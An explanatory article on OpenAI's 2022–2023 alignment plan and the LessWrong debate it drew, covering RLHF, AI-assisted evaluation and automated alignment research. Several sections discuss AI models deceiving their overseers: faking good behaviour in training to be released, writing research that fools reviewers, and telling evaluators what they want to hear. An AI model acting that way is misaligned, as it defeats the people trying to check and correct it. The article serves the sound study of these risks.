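# How OpenAI researchers explained their alignment approach on LessWrong, 2022 to 2023

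## The plan OpenAI's alignment team put forward

AI alignment means making an AI system do what the people responsible for it intend. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people at most intellectual work. In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI staff members publicly explained how they hoped to align such a system. They would train models on human feedback, then train other models to help people judge those models, and eventually leave most alignment research to AI.

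Much of the argument over this plan took place on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. LessWrong is a discussion site that started in 2009 around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning. The Alignment Forum is a smaller, more technical site whose posts also appear on LessWrong. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team and had earlier worked at the rival laboratory DeepMind, did most of the explaining. He wrote essays in his own newsletter, linked to them from the two sites and replied to comments. Jacob Hilton, another OpenAI employee, wrote mainly about the company itself. Readers disagreed with them about whether people can judge alignment research done by a machine, whether a machine able to do that research would help before it did harm, and whether OpenAI would act as the plan required.

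Leike set out the central idea in March 2022, in *A minimal viable product for alignment*. OpenAI published the official version, *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), on 24 August, under the names of Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022) appeared a day later. At the start of December, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group Yudkowsky co-founded, reported that his colleagues disagreed with the plan but praised OpenAI for publishing one, and that they challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. Leike's fullest defence, *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), followed on 5 December. In July 2023 OpenAI created a new team for the work, Superalignment, and gave it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, as Leike explained on the research podcast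 AXRP in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

### Training on human feedback

The plan started from a method OpenAI already used in its products, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next word of a text. The resulting model knows a great deal but has no particular tendency to follow instructions, and may well continue a question with more questions. RLHF changes that in stages. People first write examples of good answers, and developers train the model to imitate them. The model then produces several answers to the same prompt, and people mark which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences by giving each answer a score. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)), and training adjusts the scores to make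 the predictions fit people's choices.

In the last stage, the reward model scores the language model's answers in place of human judges, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for diverging too far from the starting model discourages strange answers that happen to score well.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI researchers applied the method to GPT-3, the company's 2020 large language model, using prompts people had submitted through its programming interface. They called the result InstructGPT. OpenAI reported in August that people preferred InstructGPT to a pretrained model a hundred times larger. It also reported that the fine-tuning used less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3 and about 20,000 hours of human feedback, or roughly ten people working full time for a year.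 Leike, Schulman and Wu concluded that developers could make models much better behaved for very little money, and hoped other companies would invest more in doing so.

Although InstructGPT won such comparisons, the three authors acknowledged that it sometimes failed to follow simple instructions, was not always truthful, did not reliably refuse harmful tasks, and sometimes gave biased or toxic responses. Some customers also found it much less creative than the pretrained models, a problem that OpenAI's researchers had missed when they ran it on public benchmarks. They took this as a reason to study alignment in products that people pay for, since customers bring a wide range of tasks and notice things that a benchmark's designers did not think of.

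The team did not expect RLHF to be sufficient to align AGI, and called it a building block for the methods they had more hope in. Most of what customers asked of OpenAI's models in 2022 was easy for a person to check, and the models were not smarter than the people checking. RLHF depends on both conditions. When people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, RLHF rewards whatever looks good to them, and a model could learn to tell its evaluators what they want to hear.

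In the February talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) drew this as a graph. As AI progresses, the difficulty of the tasks it can attempt keeps rising, but the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate does not rise with it. RLHF should start to fail around where the two lines cross.

### Helping people judge what they cannot check alone

The second part of the plan was meant to delay that point. Its main technique was recursive reward modelling, in which developers use models they have already trained to help people evaluate the next model, and people still make the final judgement.

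OpenAI's clearest example was a system for summarising novels. Judging a summary of an unfamiliar book ordinarily requires reading the book, which takes many hours for a single data point. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) divided the task into steps. Their model, a fine-tuned GPT-3, summarised short sections, then summarised those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. People who had not read the book could then judge the final summary quickly by comparing it with the chapter summaries. The final summaries were generally sensible, and about 5% matched the quality of human-written ones.

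That is a modest level of quality. The experiment had an advantage as a test of supervision, because anyone who doubted a verdict could read the book. But this also limits what the experiment shows, since the chapter summaries saved the judge time on a task the judge could have done alone. The plan would eventually need help with tasks that a person could not settle in any amount of time.

OpenAI had other prototypes by August 2022. One model browsed the web and supported its answers with quotations and links. On simple questions, people preferred its answers to human-written ones. Another model wrote criticisms of summaries, which helped people find more flaws in them. The team was also building a set of coding tasks that people would find very hard to evaluate without help.

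The word "recursive" refers to using another assistant when the first one's work becomes hard to check. In the February talk, Leike explained this by sorting tasks into levels. People can reliably judge a level-one task by themselves, so ordinary RLHF is enough. They can judge a level-two task with the help of an assistant trained only on level-one tasks. Suppose a language model writes a large program. A reviewer will not find every bug in it, but if an assistant points to a line and gives an input on which that line does the wrong thing, the reviewer can check the claim fairly easily. If demonstrating the bug takes a long and complicated test, which might itself contain mistakes, the reviewer needs a second assistant to examine the test, and the task moves up to level three.

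This scheme divides only the judging, and the model under evaluation can still do its whole task by any method. In a comment on LessWrong, Leike described a short version in which one model proposes a plan, a second identifies the plan's biggest weakness, and a person decides whether the weakness is real. The person does not have to be able to produce the plan or find the weakness.

Leike told his audience in February that the approaches were still ideas, that nobody knew how well they worked, and that he wanted to build prototypes to find out. He also described a problem he could not solve. Somebody has to know which level a task belongs to, because that determines whether the assistant deserves trust. A capable model might be better at judging this than its trainers, and could then behave well on tasks within their reach but not on the rest. He agreed with a listener that level two alone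 would achieve a lot.

### An assistant to do the research

OpenAI wanted to supervise alignment research, so the technique had to reach only as far as that work required. The company did not propose to use it directly on a superhuman machine running large parts of the world.

Leike borrowed the term "minimal viable product", or MVP, from the software business, where it means the simplest version of a product worth releasing. An alignment MVP is an AI system that is capable and aligned enough to speed up the alignment of more capable systems. Nobody knew of a solution to alignment that would work for systems of any ability. Leike thought that people might not be able to find one by themselves in the time available, if one exists, and argued that in that case they should build an AI system that could.

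In the process OpenAI described in August, AI systems would take over more and more of the research until they were devising, carrying out and improving alignment techniques themselves. Human researchers would spend less time producing ideas and more time reviewing them. Each generation of systems would work with people to make the next one better aligned. Once OpenAI had a useful model of this kind, it planned to let outside alignment researchers use it too.

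A system of roughly human ability would be enough, because much of its value would come from the quantity of work it could do. Machines work faster than people and can try many things at once. Leike asked his readers to imagine the best of a hundred alignment ideas from a future language model, and then the best of a million. He also thought the field was shorter of talented people than of ideas worth pursuing. If AI could do the researchers' work, a lab could turn money and computing power into alignment progress, which it could not easily do in 2022. The term has since spread beyond OpenAI. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith takes it from Leike but sets a slightly higher standard, applying it to automated research at or above the level of the best human experts.

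According to the August post, such a system would probably be easier to align than a general-purpose one, or one much smarter than people. In *Why I'm optimistic*, Leike wrote that it would not need to understand biology, physics or human society well, and that its developers could deliberately damage its knowledge of such subjects as a precaution. It also would not need an internet connection, goals of its own, plans over long periods, or a memory that lasted from one task to the next. Since it would not be competing for customers, its developers could use safety measures that made it slower or more expensive. It would not have to be fully aligned, either. It could fail to mention flaws it had noticed in a proposal, as long as the researchers had another way to find them.

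He argued that researchers would still have to distrust the system's output and throw away whatever they could not rigorously evaluate. Alignment research in particular called for close scrutiny, because it would shape the next generation of AI, and a system seeking power over people could try to gain it through that research.

The plan has an obvious gap, because some tasks may lie beyond every level of assisted evaluation, and a powerful AI would presumably take on some of them. In the February talk, Leike replied that researchers don't have to be able to judge every such task, as long as they can judge a technique for aligning the systems that perform them. He compared this to complexity theory, the study of how hard computational problems are to solve, where a short proof can establish facts about whole classes of problems that nobody could work through one by one. Much of the plan's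 promise depends on people being able to check the right technique with help, since supervision that covers only a few levels could then align systems on tasks well beyond those levels.

### Leike's five reasons for optimism

In December 2022, Leike organized his case under five headings: good news about AI, a modest goal, evaluation being easier than generation, the possibility of iteration, and "conviction in language models".

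The first piece of good news was the arrival of large language models. A few years earlier, the most likely path to AGI had seemed to be agents trained from scratch by reinforcement learning in games and simulated worlds. Such an agent would have pursued a simple score, such as survival or winning, with almost no knowledge of people. Its developers would have had to create a human-friendly objective from scratch and teach the agent what people care about. Large language models already contain much of that knowledge. After their initial training, they do not pursue goals of their own, and developers had found it surprisingly easy to make them behave more nicely.

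The experiments had also gone better than Leike expected. When he began testing RLHF on Atari games, he thought it reasonably likely to fail. It worked after many rounds of tuning, and others reproduced the result. Later work on summarising text showed that the method could handle goals as vague as "a good summary", which mattered because human values are vague too. Leike wrote that he would have been amazed if human feedback had then improved InstructGPT as much as a fivefold increase in model size, and it had improved the model more than a hundredfold increase would have. InstructGPT's training run took about 50,000 human comparisons and 300,000 episodes, few enough that people could have labelled every episode by hand. The model that criticised summaries also made him more hopeful about recursive reward modelling.

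Leike cautioned that current systems were not yet smarter than people, so aligning them was playing the game "on easy mode", and winning there did not guarantee a win later. But losing would have been a bad sign, so by the same logic the successes were some evidence that the approach worked. This reading is fair, and it justifies some added confidence in aligning systems a little beyond those of 2022, but less the further systems move from them. Leike himself insisted that the burden of proof always lies on whoever says that a new system is sufficiently aligned.

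The modest goal, the alignment MVP, would be useful only if people could judge what the system produced. Leike therefore relied heavily on his third reason, the claim that evaluation is easier than generation. He thought this was true in many areas. Most computer scientists believe that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't have played in. Shoppers can compare smartphones without knowing how to build one, and firms assess their employees' work in far less time than the employees spend doing it.

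Leike's closest comparison was the peer review of machine-learning papers. He estimated that a paper for NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, takes at least about a thousand hours to write, while four reviewers might spend a total of twelve hours on it. When separate committees reviewed the same papers in an experiment, they still agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, and they agreed on acceptance 94% of the time for papers singled out for a talk or special mention. Leike noted that OpenAI's data labellers agreed with one another only about 70 to 80% of the time, on much simpler material.

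He also listed exceptions. It is easier to write a signature than to tell whether a given scribble is genuine, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to recognise an encrypted one. Work designed to mislead may be much harder to judge than honest work. Reviewers who are afraid to run a piece of code might find it easier to rewrite it than to find a flaw hidden in it. He conceded that his supporting examples did not prove that the principle holds for alignment research, but he thought they were strong evidence that it does. Separately, he argued that if recognising a good alignment idea is no easier than inventing it, a person who solves the problem will be unable to convince anyone else, and research by humans alone will struggle too.

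The fourth reason was that Leike thought a problem becomes much more tractable once researchers have a system that works at all and even a rough measure of whether a change has improved it. Theoretical work on alignment had neither, and specialists often disagreed over whether a given essay was progress. OpenAI could measure how often people preferred a new model's answers, how much effort it took to make a model misbehave, and whether an AI assistant helped a human judge. To test this last one, researchers take a real answer, plant a subtle flaw in it, and show each judge either the original or the altered version, with or without an assistant. Because they planted the flaw, they know the right verdict even on a task too hard to mark in the ordinary way. Leike told his audience in February that this was the one idea to take away from the talk. He granted that every such measure becomes unreliable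 when people optimise for it hard enough, which is known as Goodhart's law, but thought a measure could still be useful for a while before researchers had to replace it.

Leike's last reason was that he saw nothing special about human cognition and expected language models to eventually overtake people at any task that starts with a limited amount of text and ends with text. Much of alignment research has that form. The August post was more guarded about timing. It said that the models of 2022 were not yet capable enough and that it was unclear when later ones would be, but that it made sense to start early. By 2023 Leike was even more confident, and told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that he thought the approach was "pretty likely going to work".

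### The limitations OpenAI listed

The August post ended with a list of ways in which the plan might fall short. One was that it gave too little weight to robustness, meaning good behaviour under unusual or hostile conditions, and to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. OpenAI admitted that it was investing too little in both and invited people with those skills to apply for jobs. OpenAI also set aside the question of whose intentions an AI system should follow, though it called the question important to its mission.

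Another limitation of the plan was that relying on AI assistance can spread and amplify an assistant's subtle biases or weaknesses. In the novel example, a chapter summary that leaves out a murder will mislead the judge about every book summary that mentions it.

The team expected a fairly continuous path from the systems of 2022 to AGI. If there were a large, sudden jump in ability instead, most of what they had learned from models like InstructGPT might not be directly useful. They also acknowledged that the hardest part of alignment might have nothing to do with producing a good training signal, which was the purpose of all their methods, but they held that such a signal would still be necessary.

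The last item on the list is that an AI system able to meaningfully speed up alignment research might be no easier to align than AGI. The team wrote that the least capable model that could help might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned, in which case OpenAI would get little help from its own systems in solving the alignment problem.

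## Whether alignment research is easier to judge than to produce

Leike's plan depends on people being able to tell good alignment research from bad. Readers challenged this assumption soon after he linked to *A minimal viable product for alignment* on the Alignment Forum in April 2022. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, wrote that the post ignored the main problem with handing the research to a machine. He argued that developers who reward a system for strategies that look promising to a reviewer also reward strategies that fool the reviewer, and that evaluation is no easier than generation when Goodhart's law is the main difficulty.

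Paul Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF and had led alignment work at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit, disagreed. He thought Wentworth had treated two separate questions as one. People who invoke Goodhart's law usually worry that an AI system will find it easier to seize control of its reward than to do a difficult task. The other question is how easily a reviewer can recognise good research, which depends on the subject. In mathematics, physics and computer science, recognising a good result is far easier than finding one, even without a formal statement of the theorem. In other fields, where everything depends on complicated judgements, it is only slightly easier. Christiano placed alignment somewhere in the middle and thought some parts of it were much easier to evaluate than others.

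Wentworth replied that the difference between fields came from their definitions. Evaluation is easy, he argued, where researchers have robust definitions of what they study, ones that still capture the intended idea when someone optimises hard against them. Suppose an engineer wants one signal to reveal nothing about another and asks for zero correlation between them. If each value of x is as likely as its negative and y = x², the correlation is zero, but knowing x tells you y exactly. Zero mutual information, a stricter condition from information theory, rules this out. Wentworth thought that alignment lacked such definitions for its central concepts and that the purpose of theoretical work on agency was to find them.

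Christiano was not persuaded, arguing that robust definitions are also easier to recognise than to invent. He wrote that recognising good work can be hard and still be easier than producing it. This answers the claim that evaluation has no advantage, but it does not show that the advantage is large enough for OpenAI's purpose, since a reviewer could be better at judging proposals than at writing them and still approve a dangerous one.

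### The counting argument

Another commenter tried to express Wentworth's worry in numbers. There are 2^10000 possible texts of 10,000 bits. Perhaps 2^1000 of them are coherent English, 2^200 are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and 2^100 of those are correct. The commenter made these figures up, but the argument depends only on there being far fewer correct proposals than promising-looking ones.

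One bit of selection halves the number of candidates. Choosing only texts that look promising provides 9,800 bits, but finding a correct one takes another 100. A proposal drawn at random from the promising ones is correct with probability 2^100/2^200 = 2^−100, or about one in 10^30. Selecting further for how promising a text looks cannot help, because all the remaining candidates already look promising. The commenter thought the missing bits might come from how a system works. If it followed the process that the most truthful human researchers use, it would reach only a tiny part of the promising set, and most of that part would be correct.

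Wentworth made the same argument about ten-page documents. He argued that there are so many possible documents, and being good is such a complicated requirement beyond looking good, that only an exponentially small fraction of the documents that look good are good.

Christiano objected that the count applies equally to people. It implies that when a person tries to write something that looks like good alignment work, nearly all the possible results are persuasive and bad. He thought this was partly true, but found it more informative to imagine delegating the research to a human sociopath. The sociopath would find it easier to fool the reviewer than to do honest work if the review is short. But if the review is long and well-informed critics look for holes, Christiano expected honest work to become easier fairly quickly, though how quickly would depend on the kind of work.

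Another comment gave hypothetical figures for longer reviews. 2^300 proposals might pass the quick checks used in training, 2^250 might survive a day of review by Christiano, 2^200 a month and 2^150 five years. If 2^100 of those remaining after five years were correct, 50 bits of selection would still be needed, and a proposal picked at random from them would have about a 1 in 10^15 chance of being correct.

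Wentworth responded to the comparison with human research by arguing that people can inspect their own reasoning. A researcher who writes a proposal knows a lot about how they arrived at it, so they can trust the process as well as the product. Researchers can also show others their thinking, and it is harder for a person to fake a whole train of thought than a conclusion. Wentworth doubted that this protection would extend to AI, whose real reasoning might be so unlike ours that inventing a human-looking train of thought would be easier than actually reasoning that way.

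For this reason, some alignment researchers hope to supervise the process. In a later comment, Leike said he understood Christiano's approach as trusting a system's output more because people had closely guided every step of producing it. He expected this to make the system somewhat less competitive, but thought that would matter less for alignment research than for a commercial product. He also thought it might take much more of people's time.

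The exchange ended on a point that each side's conclusion depended on. Christiano said that how well people can evaluate claims about alignment must affect whether delegating the research is easier than doing it. He rejected the argument that evaluation brings no advantage until it is almost perfect. Wentworth agreed that they differed on this.

Christiano was right that the counting argument is weak where it assumes a proposal is drawn at random. No researcher or AI system picks evenly from all persuasive documents, and the number of possible bad documents is little help in predicting which ones a given system will write. But a narrower form of Wentworth's concern still holds. Training on reviewers' approval rewards a misleading proposal that passes review as much as a good one, so the outcome depends on which is easier for the system to produce. Another reader pointed out that developers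 could avoid this pressure by training a model to imitate existing alignment research. That might still speed up the field, but imitation gives a model no obvious way to go far beyond the work it copies.

The disagreement continued into 2024, when Wentworth guessed in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that his views differed from Christiano's because of a single assumption Christiano made, that solutions are generally easy to check. A reader replied that Christiano did not believe this and took hiring seriously because it is hard to verify that someone is good at a job.

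### Why bad approvals matter more than missed ideas

Leike accepted much of the objection. He wrote that people would eventually find it very difficult to tell AI proposals that are good from those that only look good. He then separated two versions of the claim that evaluation is easier.

The strong version of the claim is that people without AI assistance can tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. If that were true, RLHF should in principle be enough to align the MVP. Leike thought it was unlikely, but he did not rule it out for the first systems able to do useful alignment research. The weak version is that people with AI assistance on both tasks are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. He was fairly optimistic that this assisted evaluation would be enough to supervise even superhuman alignment research.

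He also said that avoiding bad approvals matters much more than catching every good idea, because more computing power can make up for missed ideas. As an invented example, suppose one proposal in 100 is good and a reviewer passes 90% of the good ones. If the reviewer also passes 10% of the bad ones, 10,000 proposals yield 90 good approvals and 990 bad ones, so only about 8% of the approved proposals are good. If the reviewer passes 1% of the bad ones, the share rises to about 48%. To reach 90%, the reviewer could pass only about one bad proposal in a thousand.

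If a much stricter reviewer passes 9% of the good proposals and 0.1% of the bad ones, the accepted work is still about 48% good, but there is only a tenth as much of it. A lab can make up the difference by generating ten times as many proposals, but that doesn't fix a high rate of bad approvals, because the bad approvals grow along with the good ones.

The same asymmetry helps answer the theoretical objection that verification is sometimes impossible. The objection rests on the fact that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop running. As a commenter noted in a later discussion, someone who asks for a program that stops, and receives one that stops only if arithmetic contains a contradiction, can ask for another. Reviewers do not need to settle every case if they can reject the doubtful ones. Rejecting doubtful proposals helps little, though, if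 a system has learned to make bad ones look sound. The invented figures have the same limitation, since they hold the reviewer's error rate fixed while training could raise it.

### The experiment with AI critics

OpenAI's paper *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) gave the weak version some experimental support. The task was to summarise what a passage said about a particular topic. People wrote criticisms of such summaries, and the researchers fine-tuned models to imitate those criticisms. They then asked people to look for flaws in summaries with or without the model's criticisms.

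People who were shown model-written criticisms of summaries found about 50% more flaws. The criticisms helped with summaries written by models and by people, including some that people had written to mislead, which are closest to the case that worried Wentworth. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms. On most tasks they were also better at criticising their own answers, even though those answers were harder to fault.

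The result fits Leike's example of the programmer who can confirm a bug much more easily than find it. But a 50% increase does not measure how many flaws remain. If people had found four of ten flaws unaided, for example, they would have found six with help and still missed four. Finding more flaws also does not necessarily mean approving fewer bad summaries, because a reviewer may already have rejected a summary for one serious flaw, or may find three trivial flaws and miss the one that matters.

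The passages were also short enough for people to read, so the experiment did not test supervision of work that people cannot evaluate on their own. The critics had learned to imitate human criticism and had not been trained to win approval for their own side. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that even large models had relevant knowledge they could not or did not express as criticism. Such an assistant could have enough information to recognise a bad proposal without giving the reviewer a reason to reject it.

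A related difficulty is the obfuscated arguments problem, in which an AI system makes an argument with so many steps that an honest critic can tell it is wrong somewhere but cannot find the faulty step. Leike said he did not understand why this problem had changed so many people's minds so much. He expected AI-assisted supervision to provide much, but not all, of what was needed to align research models of roughly human ability. He also wanted to study how training on easy tasks carries over to hard ones, to automate interpretability, and to train and test models against deliberate attacks.

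### Wei Dai and the problem of philosophy

Leike had defended the view that evaluation is easier partly by asking how human researchers could convince one another if good proposals were no easier to recognise than to invent. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on cryptography and digital money, replied that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws, so a bad alignment proposal might win support. Even reviewers who distrusted their first impressions and kept looking for counterarguments would still have to decide when it was safe to stop and run the system. Another commenter added that human proposals may contain honest mistakes, but usually nobody has selected them for looking safe when they are not.

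Dai pointed to the history of cryptography. When someone replied that recognising a good encryption system is clearly easier than designing one, he asked how much work recognition had required. Cryptographers spent decades discovering the kinds of attack that a system must withstand. Dai guessed that once they had that knowledge, designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth as much effort. Cryptographers still cannot prove that AES is secure. Dai suggested that if they ever learned how to recognise a secure system for certain, finding one would be trivial by comparison.

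This is a strong point against estimates that count only the hours a reviewer spends on finished work. Leike's comparison of a thousand hours of writing with twelve hours of peer review leaves out the years researchers spend learning what to look for. The point also gives human researchers a reason to keep working on alignment while they wait for AI help, because that work teaches them how to judge what the AI produces.

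In a separate exchange, Dai asked how OpenAI would handle the philosophical parts of alignment. He saw two risks in automating philosophy. AI might not become good enough at it in time, or it might lead people to conclusions they would not have reached by themselves. He thought people readily accept bad philosophical ideas but somehow make progress over long periods, and that AI could make them more likely to accept bad ideas and disrupt that progress.

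Leike was less optimistic about philosophy than about technical research. He wrote that philosophy is often much harder to evaluate, and he was not sure that evaluating it is always easier than generating it. He found it easier to imagine an AI writing a persuasive manifesto that is very hard to refute than making an equally persuasive and hard-to-refute false claim about mathematics, algorithms or data. But he doubted that preventing the most serious risks would require solving many new philosophical problems. He regarded much of decision theory and game theory as a matter of how capable a model is, and thought people could postpone the question of which beings deserve moral consideration.

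Dai replied that even a short list could be a serious problem. He asked Leike how likely the approach was to work, to clearly fail, or to only appear to work while persuasive but wrong arguments fooled everyone. He worried most about the last, but thought a clear failure would also be bad if people discovered it only once AI matched them at everything except philosophy. He therefore suggested training AI simultaneously on all the kinds of reasoning that alignment research needs, so that slow progress in any of them would give an early warning.

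He also listed questions that arise even for an AI assistant, such as when it should defer to its user, what helping means when the user's goals are confused, and which computations can suffer. Leike's reply works for questions that can safely wait, but not for those that determine what counts as a successful alignment method, because reviewers need answers to them before they can approve a method.

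### How much there is to check against

Carlsmith has since divided research into three kinds, according to how people judge it. In some research, they mainly check whether a number has improved. In ordinary science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and makes new predictions, and whether the mathematics is right. In conceptual work, such as philosophy and speculation about future AI, they have much less to check against. Carlsmith thought a lot of alignment research resembles ordinary science, which people have a decent record of judging.

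Leike was encouraged that separate NeurIPS committees agreed 77% of the time. But the conference accepted only about a quarter of its submissions, so two committees choosing at random would have agreed about 62% of the time, mostly on rejections. At 77% agreement, each committee would have rejected nearly half of the papers the other accepted. Leike's own priority was to avoid bad approvals, and by that standard peer review is a less reassuring example than he made it sound.

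Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that there had been little progress on hard-to-grade tasks, and he stressed the value of making alignment progress measurable. Automated researchers could then work on problems where people can check the results, but people would still have to decide whether a measure captures what they care about. Wentworth's demand for robust definitions applies here, since a system can score better on a poor measure without making anything safer.

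### A test that could settle the question

A convincing test would have to measure bad approvals on real alignment research. Researchers could collect problems whose answers they know but the reviewers do not, then train one AI system to write honest solutions and another to write wrong ones that pass review. Reviewers would judge both, with and without an AI assistant. The results would strongly support the weak version of Leike's claim if assistance kept the rate of bad approvals very low, even after long training against the reviewers and as the system writing the proposals became more capable.

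The same test would also provide evidence on the main disagreement between Wentworth and Christiano. Christiano's view would look right if bad approvals fell steadily as reviewers improved, and Wentworth's would if they stayed common until reviewers were almost perfect. Conceptual work is the hardest part to include because researchers rarely know the correct answers. They could plant errors in sound arguments or use old disputes that later results resolved, but neither would show how reviewers cope with mistakes that nobody yet knows how to recognise.

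## Whether a research assistant would help before it did harm

Even if people can judge alignment research well enough, OpenAI's plan depends on an AI system that can do the research and is safe to use. The system must also speed up alignment more than it speeds up the arrival of dangerous AI. Readers questioned both conditions in December 2022, after MIRI invited them to criticise the plan.

Rob Bensinger's *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* (2022) presents the views of his MIRI colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They disagreed with OpenAI's approach, which they described as using "relatively unaligned AI to align AI". They were still glad that OpenAI had published it, because a company that writes down its plan has to state its crucial assumptions in one place, where others can spot inconsistencies. They asked readers to write down their own objections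 before MIRI published any, hoping that MIRI's would then be unnecessary. When a reader asked about MIRI's own plan for solving alignment, Bensinger answered that it did not currently have one.

Leike thanked people for their replies and said he would be very excited to see more critiques. He linked to his five reasons for optimism but did not expect them to persuade most of the people who had replied.

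### Good behaviour during training

One respondent to the challenge argued that even if human feedback and AI assistance together produced a training signal that captured human values perfectly, a model's high score on it would be poor evidence about the model's aims. An intelligent model that knows its developers are selecting for a goal will act as if it has that goal, if it thinks this is the only way to be released. The respondent thought developers could still select for intelligence, because a model cannot fake it.

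The respondent put this in terms of probability. Each test a model passes multiplies the odds that it is aligned by the ratio of an aligned model's chance of passing to a misaligned model's. In an invented example, the odds start at one to a thousand. If aligned models always pass and misaligned ones pass half the time, passing ten independent tests multiplies the odds by 2^10, or 1,024, which makes them about even. If misaligned models always pass too, each test multiplies the odds by one, so more tests don't change them.

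The respondent also thought the starting odds were very low, since most possible intelligent models do not share human values. This part of the argument is weak because training does not pick models at random, and the counting argument about research proposals is weak for the same reason. The claim about tests is harder to dismiss, but it applies only to a model that has its own aims, understands that it is in training, works out that good behaviour serves those aims, and almost never slips up.

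Much therefore depends on whether a model can become a useful researcher before it meets those conditions. Another commenter, who had talked to people working on language models, guessed that OpenAI expected that for a few years models would have a graduate student's research ability and essentially no capacity for deception. Leike's description of an assistant without long-term plans or lasting memory fits that expectation. A third respondent doubted it, arguing that research on deception probably requires a system to reason about other minds in some depth, and that such a system can also reason about its own training. The assistant might then become dangerous around the time it could help with the hardest part of the problem.

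Christiano took a middle position in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He considered it a completely open empirical question whether such deception would arise despite simple countermeasures. He wrote that the existing arguments made it plausible but could not justify a probability of 90% rather than 50%. He also thought that almost all the arguments that the approach would fail applied only to systems above human level, and that nobody knew how far above.

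### When trial and error fails

Leike's case relied on researchers being able to build a system, see what goes wrong and improve it. Wentworth agreed that this approach works in most fields. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he argued that humanity probably survives if it also works for alignment, so people who want to reduce the danger should focus on the cases where it does not.

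Two such cases were already familiar. In one, ability jumps suddenly, so the first design has to be right. In the other, a model behaves well in order to deceive. Wentworth thought there were simpler cases. In one, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some bugs, but they also stop reporting errors, and the program starts to fail silently. Wentworth called RLHF "uniquely terrible" because he thought it did the same thing, fixing some problems and making the rest harder to see. This can happen even if the model isn't clever, because people systematically overlook some kinds of mistake, and training on their approval favours outputs that contain those mistakes.

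People may also fail to ask the right question. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks a future model to design a cheap fusion generator that could be built in a garage. The design works and spreads around the world, but nobody thought to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb.

Christiano rejected the charge that RLHF covers up problems, arguing that developers can still train models without it, or deliberately train one with weak reviewers and have stronger reviewers check the results. RLHF then gives researchers realistic examples of models misleading their overseers to study. This is a good answer for as long as stronger reviewers exist.

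In *Godzilla Strategies* (2022), Wentworth objected to using AI to help align AI, comparing it to asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. He argued that developers use one AI to oversee another because they cannot see the relevant problems themselves, so they would also not see the overseer fail and could not recover from the error. A reader who worked for a data-storage company replied that engineers routinely build reliable machines from unreliable parts, and that an overseer whose only power is to switch the other system off would do little damage. Wentworth answered that storage engineers can use information theory to work out exactly which errors a code will catch, and that alignment has no comparable theory.

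A later reply under the essay, apparently also by Wentworth, made an important exception for using AIs as research assistants. According to the reply, this has problems but is "basically not a Godzilla plan", because a human remains in the loop. Much of what OpenAI wanted to do fits this exception. But the exception is weaker for harder work, because a reviewer who depends on AI critics to judge an assistant's research may not notice when the critics are wrong.

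A discontinuity, meaning a jump in ability large enough that lessons from earlier systems no longer apply, would also threaten the plan. One respondent to MIRI's challenge pictured the alignment team using each new model to work out how to align that model, while colleagues were already building the next. This would be safe only if OpenAI could hold back the next model until the alignment work was ready, or if the current model could not cause a disaster in the meantime. The respondent saw no evidence that OpenAI could hold a model back. OpenAI had acknowledged that a large jump would undermine its approach and that even the least capable useful assistant might already be too dangerous, but the respondent complained that it had not explained how it would find out whether either was true.

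A respondent who went through the plan line by line on 10 December was more favourable, calling it "surprisingly good", and thought it might work if several unknowns turned out well. The respondent compared it to crossing a minefield with balloons at one end and world-destroying weapons at the other. In this comparison, OpenAI proposed to walk around the safer end, record what went off and look for a pattern. The respondent considered this reasonable as long as OpenAI could tell when the ground was becoming dangerous and would turn back if it found no pattern. All of OpenAI's methods would fail at a high enough level of intelligence, the respondent believed, but they might work until a later model suggested something better.

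The same respondent asked what OpenAI would do if a model wrote an argument that convinced a programmer the world was flat. The respondent proposed deleting the model and everything it had written, and sending the programmer on at least six months' paid leave.

The modest goal of Leike's plan was its main protection against a discontinuity in AI progress. Trial and error had to work only until researchers had an assistant of roughly human ability, and he expected fairly continuous progress up to that point. The critics' examples of vastly superhuman systems therefore do not directly refute the plan, but they do show how much it depends on the assistant being able to finish the alignment work before its successors arrive.

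### Who would use the assistant

Leike himself had written in March 2022 that a system very similar to an alignment MVP might speed up AI progress more than alignment progress, because empirical alignment research involves much the same daily work as other machine-learning research. By the time AI could contribute significantly to alignment, it might already be automating the rest of the field. Leike thought this would very likely happen anyway once models were capable enough, in which case building an alignment MVP would not change the overall pace. He also wrote that his team wanted to focus on tasks especially helpful to alignment, but might see only limited gains before machine-learning research was automated.

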